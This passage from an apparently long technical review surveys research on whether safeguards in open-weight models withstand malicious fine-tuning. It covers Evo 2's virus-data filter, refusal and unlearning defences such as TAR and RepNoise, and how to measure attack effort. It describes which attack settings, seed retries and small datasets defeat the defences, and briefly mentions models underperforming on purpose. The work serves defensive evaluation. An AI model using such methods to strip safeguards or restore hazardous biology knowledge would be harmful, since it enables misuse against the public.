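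### A genome model trained without certain viruses

All these experiments removed knowledge that a model once had. A harder case is a model that never saw the dangerous data but may have learned something equivalent from the rest of its training data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that reads and predicts DNA sequences. To make it less useful for designing pathogens, its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests they call BioRiskEval to measure how well this exclusion holds up in the seven-billion-parameter version of the model.

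Wei and colleagues first tested how well Evo 2 predicts viral sequences. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each position. Guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus and measured its perplexity on the missing species, once with papillomaviruses and once with relatives of the herpes simplex virus. Both times, perplexity on the missing species fell within 50 steps to its level on harmless bacterial sequences from Evo 2's own training data. This took less than an hour on one H100 chip.

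They then left out one genus and trained on the rest of its family. In the papillomavirus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on the missing genus by about 20%, but it remained higher than on the familiar sequences. In the herpesvirus family, 2,000 steps did not significantly lower perplexity on the missing genus.

The species result is fast, but it is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. Wei and colleagues point out that species in the same genus have very similar genomes, so a model can learn much about one from its relatives. If Evo 2 had already known most of what it needed, a few steps of training on related viruses might have been enough to bring out the missing genus too. Its failure there fits better with new learning that carries over to close relatives and fades with evolutionary distance. Whether the knowledge is hidden or new matters little to someone who wants to restore the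 capability. Filtering out a species gives little protection if the attacker has the genomes of its relatives, and fine-tuning on a few representative species may work about as well as using a complete collection.

The second test measures how well the model ranks mutations in viral proteins by their effect, using published laboratory measurements of about 156,000 mutations in 16 datasets. The score is a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, Evo 2 averaged 0.034. After 2,000 steps on viral sequences, which took about 29 hours on one H100, it averaged 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered these viruses out of its training data. The score rose steadily, without the early jump that hidden knowledge might produce.

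In a third experiment, Wei and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts a measurement from the model's internal activity, without changing the model's weights. On mutations it had not seen, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159 using the original Evo 2. Fine-tuning hardly improved the probe, even though it brought the model's own rankings closer to the probe's level. This is the best evidence in the study for the hidden-knowledge view. The original Evo 2 seems to have contained a signal about mutations that it did not use in its predictions, and fine-tuning may have done more to teach the model to use that signal than to add a new one.

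But some of the probe's success must come from its own training, because Wei and colleagues fitted it to 5,600 mutations with known effects. As a check, they fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's probe scored 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's score at about 0.10. A probe on a model with no special knowledge of genomes therefore reached roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score, and only the remaining third is clearly due to Evo 2.

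The results for virulence were similar. Wei and colleagues fitted a probe on 37 of 369 records of how lethal influenza strains are in mice and tested it on the other 332. The best correlation from any layer of Evo 2 was 0.46, 77% higher than Llama's best of about 0.26. Fine-tuning on influenza sequences raised Evo 2's best correlation by only 5%, although perplexity on those sequences fell sharply within the first 100 steps. A learning curve for perplexity alone would therefore have shown a large gain when the ability to predict virulence had barely changed.

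Wei and colleagues reasonably conclude that filtering should not be the only defence for such models. They call the correlations modest and say Evo 2's current abilities are not readily usable for harm. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. The virulence data cover only influenza, and the study tested only one filtered model.

A control is missing here too. Evo 2 was trained without the data, and nobody has trained an otherwise identical version with it. ESM 2 differs from Evo 2 in size, design and type of data, so matching ESM 2's score doesn't show that fine-tuning undid the filter. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have scored 0.17 on mutations, in which case 2,000 steps of fine-tuning recovered nearly all of that performance, or 0.40, in which case more than half was still missing.

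### Fast learning without hidden knowledge

Evo 2 also illustrates the most general objection to this view. A model trained on many genomes will learn about a new virus quickly because it has already learned how genes and proteins work, just as a Spanish speaker learns Italian quickly without already knowing it. Fast learning can therefore come from general skill as well as from hidden knowledge. A control rules out general skill as the explanation only if it has the same general skill as the model being tested, which is why Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models of equal general ability. A smaller or less trained control would learn everything more slowly, making any unlearned model look as though it had retained hidden knowledge.

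Supporters of the view can answer that as a model's general skill increases, it matters less whether the model already had a dangerous capability or learned it quickly. If a model can work out dangerous virology from ordinary biology after a few dozen training steps, a developer has little reason to be reassured that the virology was not in the weights beforehand. This is a fair point about risk, but it gives up the original inference, because speed then shows how close the model is to the capability rather than whether it already has it.

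A model can show the same early rise because it is learning how to take the test, which is probably why training on false biology raised the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A tester can reduce this effect by first training the unlearned model and the control on the same format with a harmless subject, and starting to count steps only when neither improves any more. It also helps to test on facts that the training text leaves out, as Deeb and Roger did, because a model cannot learn a particular person's birthday from the test format.

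For the largest models, a matched control would require a second training run costing millions of dollars, which a developer is unlikely to pay for just to interpret a learning curve. The developer could instead fine-tune the model separately on unrelated text, on part of the removed facts, and on harmless questions worded like the test. If the missing knowledge returns in any of these runs, the developer can be fairly confident that the model already had it. The knowledge could still be there even if none of the runs restores it, because the developer has ruled out only these ways of bringing it back.

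## Does measured resistance last when training continues?

A tester can rule out only the attacks it has tried, each for a limited number of training steps. If a model still refuses harmful requests after 500 steps of hostile training, someone who holds the weights can continue to 5,000. People who value delay need the measured delay to hold against attackers who train for longer than the tester did or in a different way. Others look only at the highest level of capability that training can reach, and they expect the delay to vanish because they think any long enough run reaches the same level.

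### Doubling the training budget

The doubling check mentioned earlier comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, recommends the check along with a plot of the attack's success against the number of iterations. If doubling the iterations increases success, the tester stopped too early and the defence looks stronger than it is. In fine-tuning, the iterations are training steps, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

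If a model follows the simple learning curve from earlier, the check also shows roughly how much improvement is still to come. Let g₁ be the gain over the first T steps and g₂ the gain over the next T. The final level is then

L = C(2T) + g₂² / (g₁ − g₂)

The invented model B gains 0.197 in its first 500 steps and 0.119 in the next 500, reaching 0.616. The formula adds about 0.18 and recovers the true final level of 0.80. Real curves are less regular, and a small error in either gain can change the estimate a lot, so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast of the final level.

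A flat curve can also mean that the attack doesn't work. If training wrecks the model in the first few steps, doubling the run changes nothing, and the safeguard appears perfect. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends attacking a similar model without the defence, to confirm that the attack works. It warns that its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

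### What defenders assume about the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues applied the doubling idea to malicious fine-tuning. They first surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Of the fifteen, twelve aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour and three to make harmful training ruin the model. They then grouped the defences by what each assumes about the attacker.

| What the defender assumes | What the defender does before release | Examples |
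|---|---|---|
| The attacker will change the model only slightly | Trains the model to stay safe under small shifts in its weights or internal activity | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| The attacker needs the model's existing internal features for harmful material | Scrambles those features | RepNoise |
| The attacker will behave much like a short simulated attack | Simulates one or more steps of harmful training and penalises their success | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
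| The attacker cannot make the model harmful without damaging it | Ties harmful learning to a loss of general ability | SEAM, SDD |

Zloczower and colleagues argue that nothing enforces these assumptions after release. With enough training, an attacker can move the model beyond the small shifts or the short simulation that the defender prepared for. This is a good reason to doubt the defences, but it does not prove that they fail. A safeguard may keep working outside the region its developer planned for, or that region may be so wide that leaving it takes more resources than most attackers have.

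### Six defences over 3,375 steps

To find out, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned every defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three full passes, once at each of three learning rates spanning a tenfold range, for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they attacked the undefended originals in the same way.

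Each model was tested at 21 points during the run, spaced more closely near the start. At each point, the model responded to 600 general questions and 1,000 harmful requests, and the StrongREJECT judge scored its responses to the harmful requests.

In all 72 defended runs, the model's harmfulness score was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so the 72 include some small ones. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defences. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. The largest gap, 0.013, is roughly the sampling error of a score based on 1,000 requests, so by then the defences made no measurable difference.

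Other runs ended differently, as these four at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine on Llama-2 is the worst of these for the defender, because the attacker gets a model that is more compliant and more capable than the released one. CTRAP hindered the attacker somewhat, since Zephyr lost about 13% of its general ability. VAA on Qwen3 left a model that did little better than guessing on general questions. But the model's harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in the run, and an attacker could have saved a copy then. That copy's usefulness would depend on how much ability the model had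 already lost.

VAA on Zephyr is the exception, because its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But the defence reduced the model's general ability score at release by more than a third, from 0.664 for the original Zephyr to 0.425. The attack also ended before the defence failed, and Zloczower and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the defence would survive a longer one.

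They conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. Their results suggest that the delay is often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training steps as in the undefended model. Later test points each came after about 1.5 times as many steps as the one before, so a modest delay would be hard to see. The learning rate also climbed over the first tenth of each run, so the early points do not show how little training an attacker would need in a shorter run.

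The study measures compliance with harmful requests, not new knowledge. SAM-unlearning was built to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to make the model refuse, so its failure here is only weak evidence about how well it removes knowledge. The second and third passes also repeated the same 9,000 examples. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an attacker uses more compute, but it doesn't show what happens when a safeguard forces the attacker to find more data.

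### Repeating the published attacks

Attackers can change more than the length of training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran published attacks on RepNoise and TAR, staying mostly within the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed to resist.

The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper's code always presented the examples in the same order, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. The published result fell within the range of the new ones, so it was genuine but happened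 to favour the defence.

TAR's developers claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks, each 1,000 steps long, with five random seeds. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama 3. The defence therefore failed with a fifth of the training it was supposed to withstand.

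An attacker can try several seeds and keep the best model. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five runs have an 83% chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs 3.3 runs on average to get one. Someone who values delay could fairly say that such a safeguard roughly triples the amount of training an attacker needs, but that is far less protection than a reader would infer from a table showing one failed run.

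Software and settings also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard version, the attacks on both defences became more reliable. They also found that some attacks on TAR had probably failed because the first few weight updates were extremely large and damaged the model. A learning-rate schedule that kept those updates small removed most of the problem. A tester who had only doubled the length of the failed runs might have seen no change and wrongly concluded that TAR was durable.

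Even the score before an attack can mislead. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the level of random guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full written answers, the same model scored above 45% without any further training. (A later version did not have this weakness, but it became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.)

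The TAR results also looked better because the developers' main table averaged over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on one dataset, and only two used LoRA, which both the developers and Qi and colleagues found could defeat the defence. If the two LoRA attacks raised accuracy to 60% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 27.5%, and the defence would look almost perfect even though anyone using LoRA could defeat it.

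Qi and colleagues leave room for limited claims of resistance, which they compare to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful to someone who values delay, if the tools and time are realistic. The researchers also acknowledge that a defence might make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case, a possibility they did not test. Their results weaken the published claims about RepNoise and TAR more than the general idea that defences can slow attackers down.

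### Searching for the strongest attack

Since small changes in an attack's settings can decide the result, a fair test has to search for settings that make the attack work well. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, did this for 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences. It used nine attacks, most of which fine-tuned the model on harmful or harmless data, while one altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights. An automated search tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, for 7,560 trials in all. The most harmful result from each search was kept, provided it stayed within the limit on lost general ability described earlier.

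The table gives some of the main results, again as StrongREJECT scores.

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models with 7–8 billion parameters | 0.82–0.85 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The most effective attack on each of the 21 models produced a score above 0.74. CRL, a defence related to circuit breaking, helped mainly against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the defended model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. TAR lowered the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76, but the released TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the original Llama 3. The limit on lost ability is measured against the defended model, so the attacker also ended up with a much weaker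 model than the original.

In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, resistance to a weak attack did not carry over to a stronger one. They adjusted the settings of two defences, Booster and TAR, to resist an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Against this attack, the adjusted settings reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for a version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. A developer who had run only the weak attack could have reported Booster as an almost complete success. The two attacks differ in their share of harmful data as well as their length, so extra training may not fully explain the failure.

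TamperBench and the 72 runs both measure refusals. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93.

### Removed knowledge that returns within 16 steps

Unlearning might last longer than refusal training, because it is meant to remove the knowledge itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. Its fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows the scores of five of the methods before any attack and after the most effective attack on the model's weights or internal activity.

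| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 36% |

A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So few examples could hardly have taught the model that much new biology, which suggests the gain was mostly relearning.

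TAR resisted best, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. However, the model scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to write fluently. TAR's measured resistance also depends on the length of the test. It looks strong after 16 steps, but Qi and colleagues raised a TAR model's score above 60% within 1,000 steps. The two teams may have used different copies of the model, but the shorter runs alone would have given a tester little warning of this increase.

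The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted attack far longer than any of these, but the people who built those models also designed and ran the attack.

### Defenders' numbers and outsiders' numbers

Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is only around several hundred steps. They add that when a method lasts longer, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency.

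This comparison measures one side in examples and the other in steps, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Training on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps in batches of eight but only about 156 in batches of 64, which is fewer than the outsiders' figure. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both sides in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

The gap is still real for TAR, because the claimed 5,000 steps and the failure within 1,000 are both counted in steps. There is also reason to expect a gap in other cases, even when developers act in good faith. Developers have to choose their test attacks while they are designing the defence, and they improve it until it withstands those attacks. An outsider brings attacks they did not prepare for, so the outsider's number is better evidence of how the defence would hold up against real attackers.

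### What would settle the matter

For refusals, the evidence suggests that measured resistance disappears as training continues. Four research teams used different models, settings and attacks, and most defences failed under all of them. The evidence is weaker on how long defences delay this, because a defended model and an undefended one can reach the same final level at very different speeds.

The most useful missing number is the defended model's time to reach the danger level divided by the undefended original's, using the best available attack on each. If the undefended model reaches that level after 100 steps and the defended one after 110, the defence offers almost no protection. If the defended model needs 5,000 steps, and the ratio stays high across different seeds, settings and danger levels, the delay is real even though both models eventually become dangerous.

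An outside team would have to run these tests until the curve is flat. To double the training budget properly, the team would have to start a new run of twice the length. Zloczower and colleagues, like many researchers, used a schedule that reduces the learning rate almost to zero by the last step, so a curve can level off near the end of a run even if the model could still learn more. In a new run with its own schedule, the learning rate would stay high for longer, and a model that had only appeared to stop learning would probably improve further.

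The team would also need to run each attack several times and use varied attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, advises testers to repeat any attack that starts from a random point and to include attacks with substantially different strategies, because similar ones tend to give similar results. The team should report the strongest attack's result separately from the average.

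The best candidates for such a test are the models whose safeguards were still working when their runs ended. Testing VAA on Zephyr would show whether any safeguard on refusals can withstand an attacker who keeps training, though VAA greatly reduced the model's ability. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* matter more, because they resisted without a visible loss of general ability. An outside team could run the original attack for twice as long and, in separate runs, vary the amount of biology text as suggested earlier.

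## Steps, tokens, compute or elapsed time: which index to use

The index of a learning curve is the quantity a tester puts on its horizontal axis, and choosing a different index can change which of two models looks safer. Running an attack for twice as long can mean twice as many steps, tokens, arithmetic operations or hours. These are interchangeable if the tester keeps the model, batch size and hardware unchanged, but between studies they can differ more than a hundredfold. Casper and colleagues count the lack of a common measure among the problems that current testing toolkits have not solved.

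### One attack measured five ways

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail about the attack on their filtered models to convert it from one index to another. The conversions are

tokens = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

chip-hours = number of chips × hours of running time

The six in the second line is a rule of thumb. For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out the correction.

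The attack used 305 million tokens, or about 9,300 steps at 32,768 (16 × 2,048) tokens per step. For a model with 6.86 billion weights, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The attack ran for 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. The table compares these figures with those for the same model's pretraining.

| Index | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
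| Elapsed time | 17 hours | about 122 hours | 14% |
| Steps | about 9,300 | about 131,000 | 7% |
| Chip-hours | 34 | about 15,600 | 0.2% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.06% |
| Compute | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.06% |

The filtered models withstood an attack that lasted a seventh as long as their original training but used less than a thousandth of the compute, so a defender and a critic could truthfully describe the same attack very differently. The attack's share of pretraining is much larger in steps than in tokens because each pretraining batch contained 128 times as much text as an attack batch. The share in elapsed time is larger still because pretraining ran on 128 chips and the attack on two.

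Relative to pretraining, the attack is about four times larger in chip-hours than in compute, although the two kinds of chip have the same nominal speed for this arithmetic. By the formula above, each chip did about 400 trillion operations a second in the pretraining run and only about 100 trillion in the attack. Smaller batches, less carefully tuned software or pauses to test the model could explain the lower rate. The formula is also approximate. It assumes six operations per weight and token, but O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 in pretraining, mainly because they recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. LoRA needs fewer than six because it doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

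A tester needs a rental price to convert chip-hours into dollars, and that price varies with the supplier and contract length. The attack cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, or about $200 at $6. One pretraining run would cost about $47,000 at $3. Casper and colleagues estimate that a long attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Their estimate is a little low for this attack, which would need at least 34 chips to finish in an hour.

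### What steps and tokens leave out

A step count gives the number of weight updates, but not the amount of text in each one or how far the weights moved. With batches of 512 sequences instead of 16, O'Brien and colleagues could have processed the same text in about 290 steps. With fewer updates, the model would probably have learned less from that text, but a higher learning rate can make up for some of the difference.

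Earlier attacks rank differently by length when measured in examples instead of steps. According to O'Brien and colleagues' list of the largest settings in each study, Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, and Qi and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 steps with up to 64 examples per step. Łucki and colleagues' attack was three times as long in steps. But if Qi and colleagues used their largest batch in their longest run, their model processed 64,000 examples, about 21 times as many as Łucki and colleagues' model.

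The learning rate can distort a step count just as badly. Early in training, a model needs roughly ten times as many steps to make the same progress at a tenth of the rate, so an attack with a low rate can make a weak safeguard look durable. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002 in their fine-tuning attacks. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and kept whichever restored the missing knowledge in the fewest steps. For their largest model this was 0.0005, which is 25 times higher. The models differ too much in size to conclude that O'Brien and colleagues chose badly, but a step in one study is not equivalent to a step in the other.

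Steps are still convenient for comparing several defences on one model under identical settings. They are a poor basis for limiting how much customers of a fine-tuning service can train, because a customer could get around a cap of 500 steps by asking for larger batches. A cap on tokens would prevent this workaround.

A token count measures how much text a model processes, whatever the batch size. However, it counts encyclopaedia and virology tokens equally, although only the virology taught the filtered models anything about biological threats. It also counts repeated text in full. The 305 million tokens in the attack were two passes through about 152 million, so an attacker would have to collect only half as much text. Judging whether a shortage of data would stop an attacker requires the number of distinct tokens and a description of where they came from.

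Tokens also differ in size between models. Different language models split the same sentence into different tokens, and Evo 2, the genome model that Wei and colleagues tested, reads DNA one letter at a time. A million tokens of DNA is therefore hardly comparable to a million tokens of English.

A token count also ignores model size. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a million tokens takes ten times as much arithmetic as training one with seven billion. Compute accounts for this difference, so it is the natural choice for comparing models of different sizes, or for comparing an attack with the original training. But it doesn't measure the price of the data or the skill of the attackers, and an expert's successful run can use the same number of operations as a beginner's failed one.

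### Machine hours, working hours and calendar time

Elapsed time can mean machine time, the team's working time or calendar time. Machine time depends on how many chips the attacker has, so chip-hours are easier to compare than hours. Attackers also pay for chip-hours, which include the inefficiency that the compute formula leaves out.

Wei and colleagues reported their fine-tuning of Evo 2 in chip-hours. The 50 steps that brought predictions for a missing virus species down to the level of familiar DNA took 0.72 hours on an H100, and the 2,000 steps that improved its rankings of mutations took 28.9. At $3 an hour, the runs would cost about $2 and $87. Both took about 52 seconds per step, against about 13 chip-seconds in the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. That attack ran for almost five times as many steps as the longer Evo 2 run but used only about 18% more chip-hours, before adjusting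 for the different chips. The two Evo 2 runs used different tests, so the fortyfold difference between them doesn't mean that one virus was harder to learn than another.

The cost of a single successful run also understates the attacker's total cost if they had to search for settings that work. Hossain and colleagues' automated search tried 40 settings for each attack. Forty runs as long as O'Brien and colleagues' would use 1,360 chip-hours and cost about $4,100 at the same assumed price, but the learning curve of the successful run would show only 34 of those hours.

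The team's working time can be much longer than either. Suppose a group spends three weeks assembling text and 17 hours training. A safeguard that makes the training ten times longer adds a little over six days, and the group can avoid most of that by renting more chips. A safeguard that doubles the amount of text needed might add another three weeks, and more chips would not shorten that. Working hours are therefore the best index for judging who could carry out an attack, but they depend heavily on the people involved, and testers rarely record them.

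Calendar time matters most to a developer that is about to release weights permanently, because the weights stay the same while attackers' tools improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes two of these improvements. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, while cheaper hardware reduces the price of that compute. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for an attack each year and the price of each operation falls by 30% a year. After three years, an attack that used to cost $100 needs an eighth of the compute and costs about $4. It may still need as much specialist text, though better models may have made that text easier to produce.

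To plot capability against calendar time, a tester has to run a new attack on the same weights for each point, using the best methods, data and helper models available at that date. One long training run can't produce this curve. Calendar time is therefore the slowest index to measure, and a developer who needs an answer before release can only estimate the curve.

### Token-level filtering and wasted compute

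Researchers can also express the result in units of compute. Rathi and Radford did this when they tested whether removing individual tokens from pretraining data works better than removing whole documents. They trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to keep them ignorant of medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a proxy because models this small would show too little dangerous knowledge to measure.

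Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still misses much of the unwanted text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Their token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of all documents. They therefore tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank marker.

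To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can describe. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with some neighbouring tokens, and trained a classifier that needs much less compute on those labels. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

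To express that loss as wasted compute, Rathi and Radford used a method called matched loss. They trained unfiltered models of increasing size and plotted each one's loss (its prediction error) on medical text against its training compute. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line. They then took the loss of a filtered model and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

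slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute of the equally poor unfiltered model

Among the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the one trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering produced a smaller slowdown, about 30-fold.

These factors look so large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1. A model whose loss is 40% higher than expected for its compute then has a slowdown of about 30, and one whose loss is 2.4 times the expected value has a slowdown of about 7,000. With these invented figures, token removal leaves the medical loss about 70% higher than document filtering does, although the slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200.

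The larger figure may also be based on little evidence. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, as it usually does in such experiments, a 61-million-parameter model uses about 1/890 of the compute of the largest one. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to less compute than the smallest model in the stated range uses. Either Rathi and Radford extended the line beyond that range, or they included the 13-million-parameter model in their appendix.

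Other tests support the main finding. They matter because loss masking acts directly on the loss, which could make the model look less capable than it is. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions but did not do noticeably worse on unrelated subjects. In written answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Filtering worked best from the beginning of training, and starting it 40% of the way through made the slowdown about ten times smaller. The models' ignorance of medicine did not make them harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one and hardly ever refused ordinary requests by mistake.

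### Why the slowdown does not measure resistance

The 7,000-fold slowdown compares two models trained from scratch on general web text, so it doesn't measure how much more training an attacker would need. An attacker starts with a finished model that already handles language and biology well, and can train it only on medical data.

Rathi and Radford tested that attack separately. They took the filtered models and an unfiltered model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and fine-tuned each on medical research papers until its loss matched that of the untreated, unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the least text. Document filtering needed 1.5 times as much, loss masking three times and token removal 13 times. Token removal therefore beat document filtering more than 200-fold in wasted compute but only about ninefold in fine-tuning tokens.

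The slowdown measures how little a model can do at release, not how easily training can restore the rest, and the RMU model makes this difference especially clear. Before fine-tuning, its loss on the medical test text was three times that of the token-removal model, so the matched-loss method would presumably have given it an even larger slowdown than 7,000. Yet its loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, and it recovered before any of the other models.

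The two measures change in opposite directions as models grow. The slowdown from filtering increased with model size, which suggests that filtering becomes more effective. But larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining compute, which suggests that every defence becomes weaker. Filtering weakened more slowly than RMU, so its relative advantage still grew. The largest models also used hundreds of times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, so a smaller share can still be a larger absolute amount, which is what an attacker has to supply.

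The fine-tuning results are more relevant for someone releasing weights, but they have limits. Medical papers are plentiful and free, so needing 13 times as many may hinder an attacker very little. Rathi and Radford also judged recovery by prediction error and did not check whether the fine-tuned models could answer medical questions. They acknowledge that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through a filter.

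### Effective compute

Matched loss is closely related to effective compute, which developers use to compare models trained with different methods. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and last year's methods would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ to reach the same test loss. The new model's effective compute, relative to last year's methods, is 4 × 10²⁵. Effective compute helps a developer decide whether a new model is far enough beyond the last one to need new tests, even if both used the same number of operations.

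A model's effective compute depends on the text used to measure it. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest model with token removal has an effective compute of less than a seven-thousandth of its actual compute, while on unrelated subjects it has nearly all of it. A developer who reported only the second figure would miss the effect of the filter. Missing a gain in a dangerous subject is worse than missing a reduction, and a model whose general loss has improved only modestly could have improved greatly in virology from a small amount of specialist text.

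Heim and Koessler list several other weaknesses of effective compute. Researchers have not agreed on which test to use, or whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning. Test loss improves smoothly and is easy to measure, but it is only loosely related to real-world harm. Benchmark scores are more closely related to harm, but they can jump suddenly, vary with the prompt's wording, and give developers a reason to make a model underperform on purpose. Nobody can measure effective compute before training the model. Heim and Koessler also worry that people may mistake it for a complete measure of risk because it combines training compute with ability, when it is only as good as the test used to calculate it.

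Fine-tuning shows why raw compute alone isn't enough. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. But they cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining can raise ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Plotted against raw compute, such a gain looks almost vertical, and a developer that tracked only total compute would hardly notice the change.

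A tester who uses effective compute as the index of a learning curve should calculate it from something other than the score being plotted. If effective compute is calculated from a biology score and the same score is plotted against it, every model will lie on the same line by construction. If the index is based on loss on general text, for example, the curve shows whether dangerous ability is rising faster than general ability.

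### Choosing an index

The choice of index can matter a lot, as an example with two hypothetical models, F and G, shows. A tester fine-tunes both in batches of 32,768 tokens until they reach the same danger level. The chips perform 100 trillion operations a second and cost $3 an hour, and suitable text costs $100 per million tokens.

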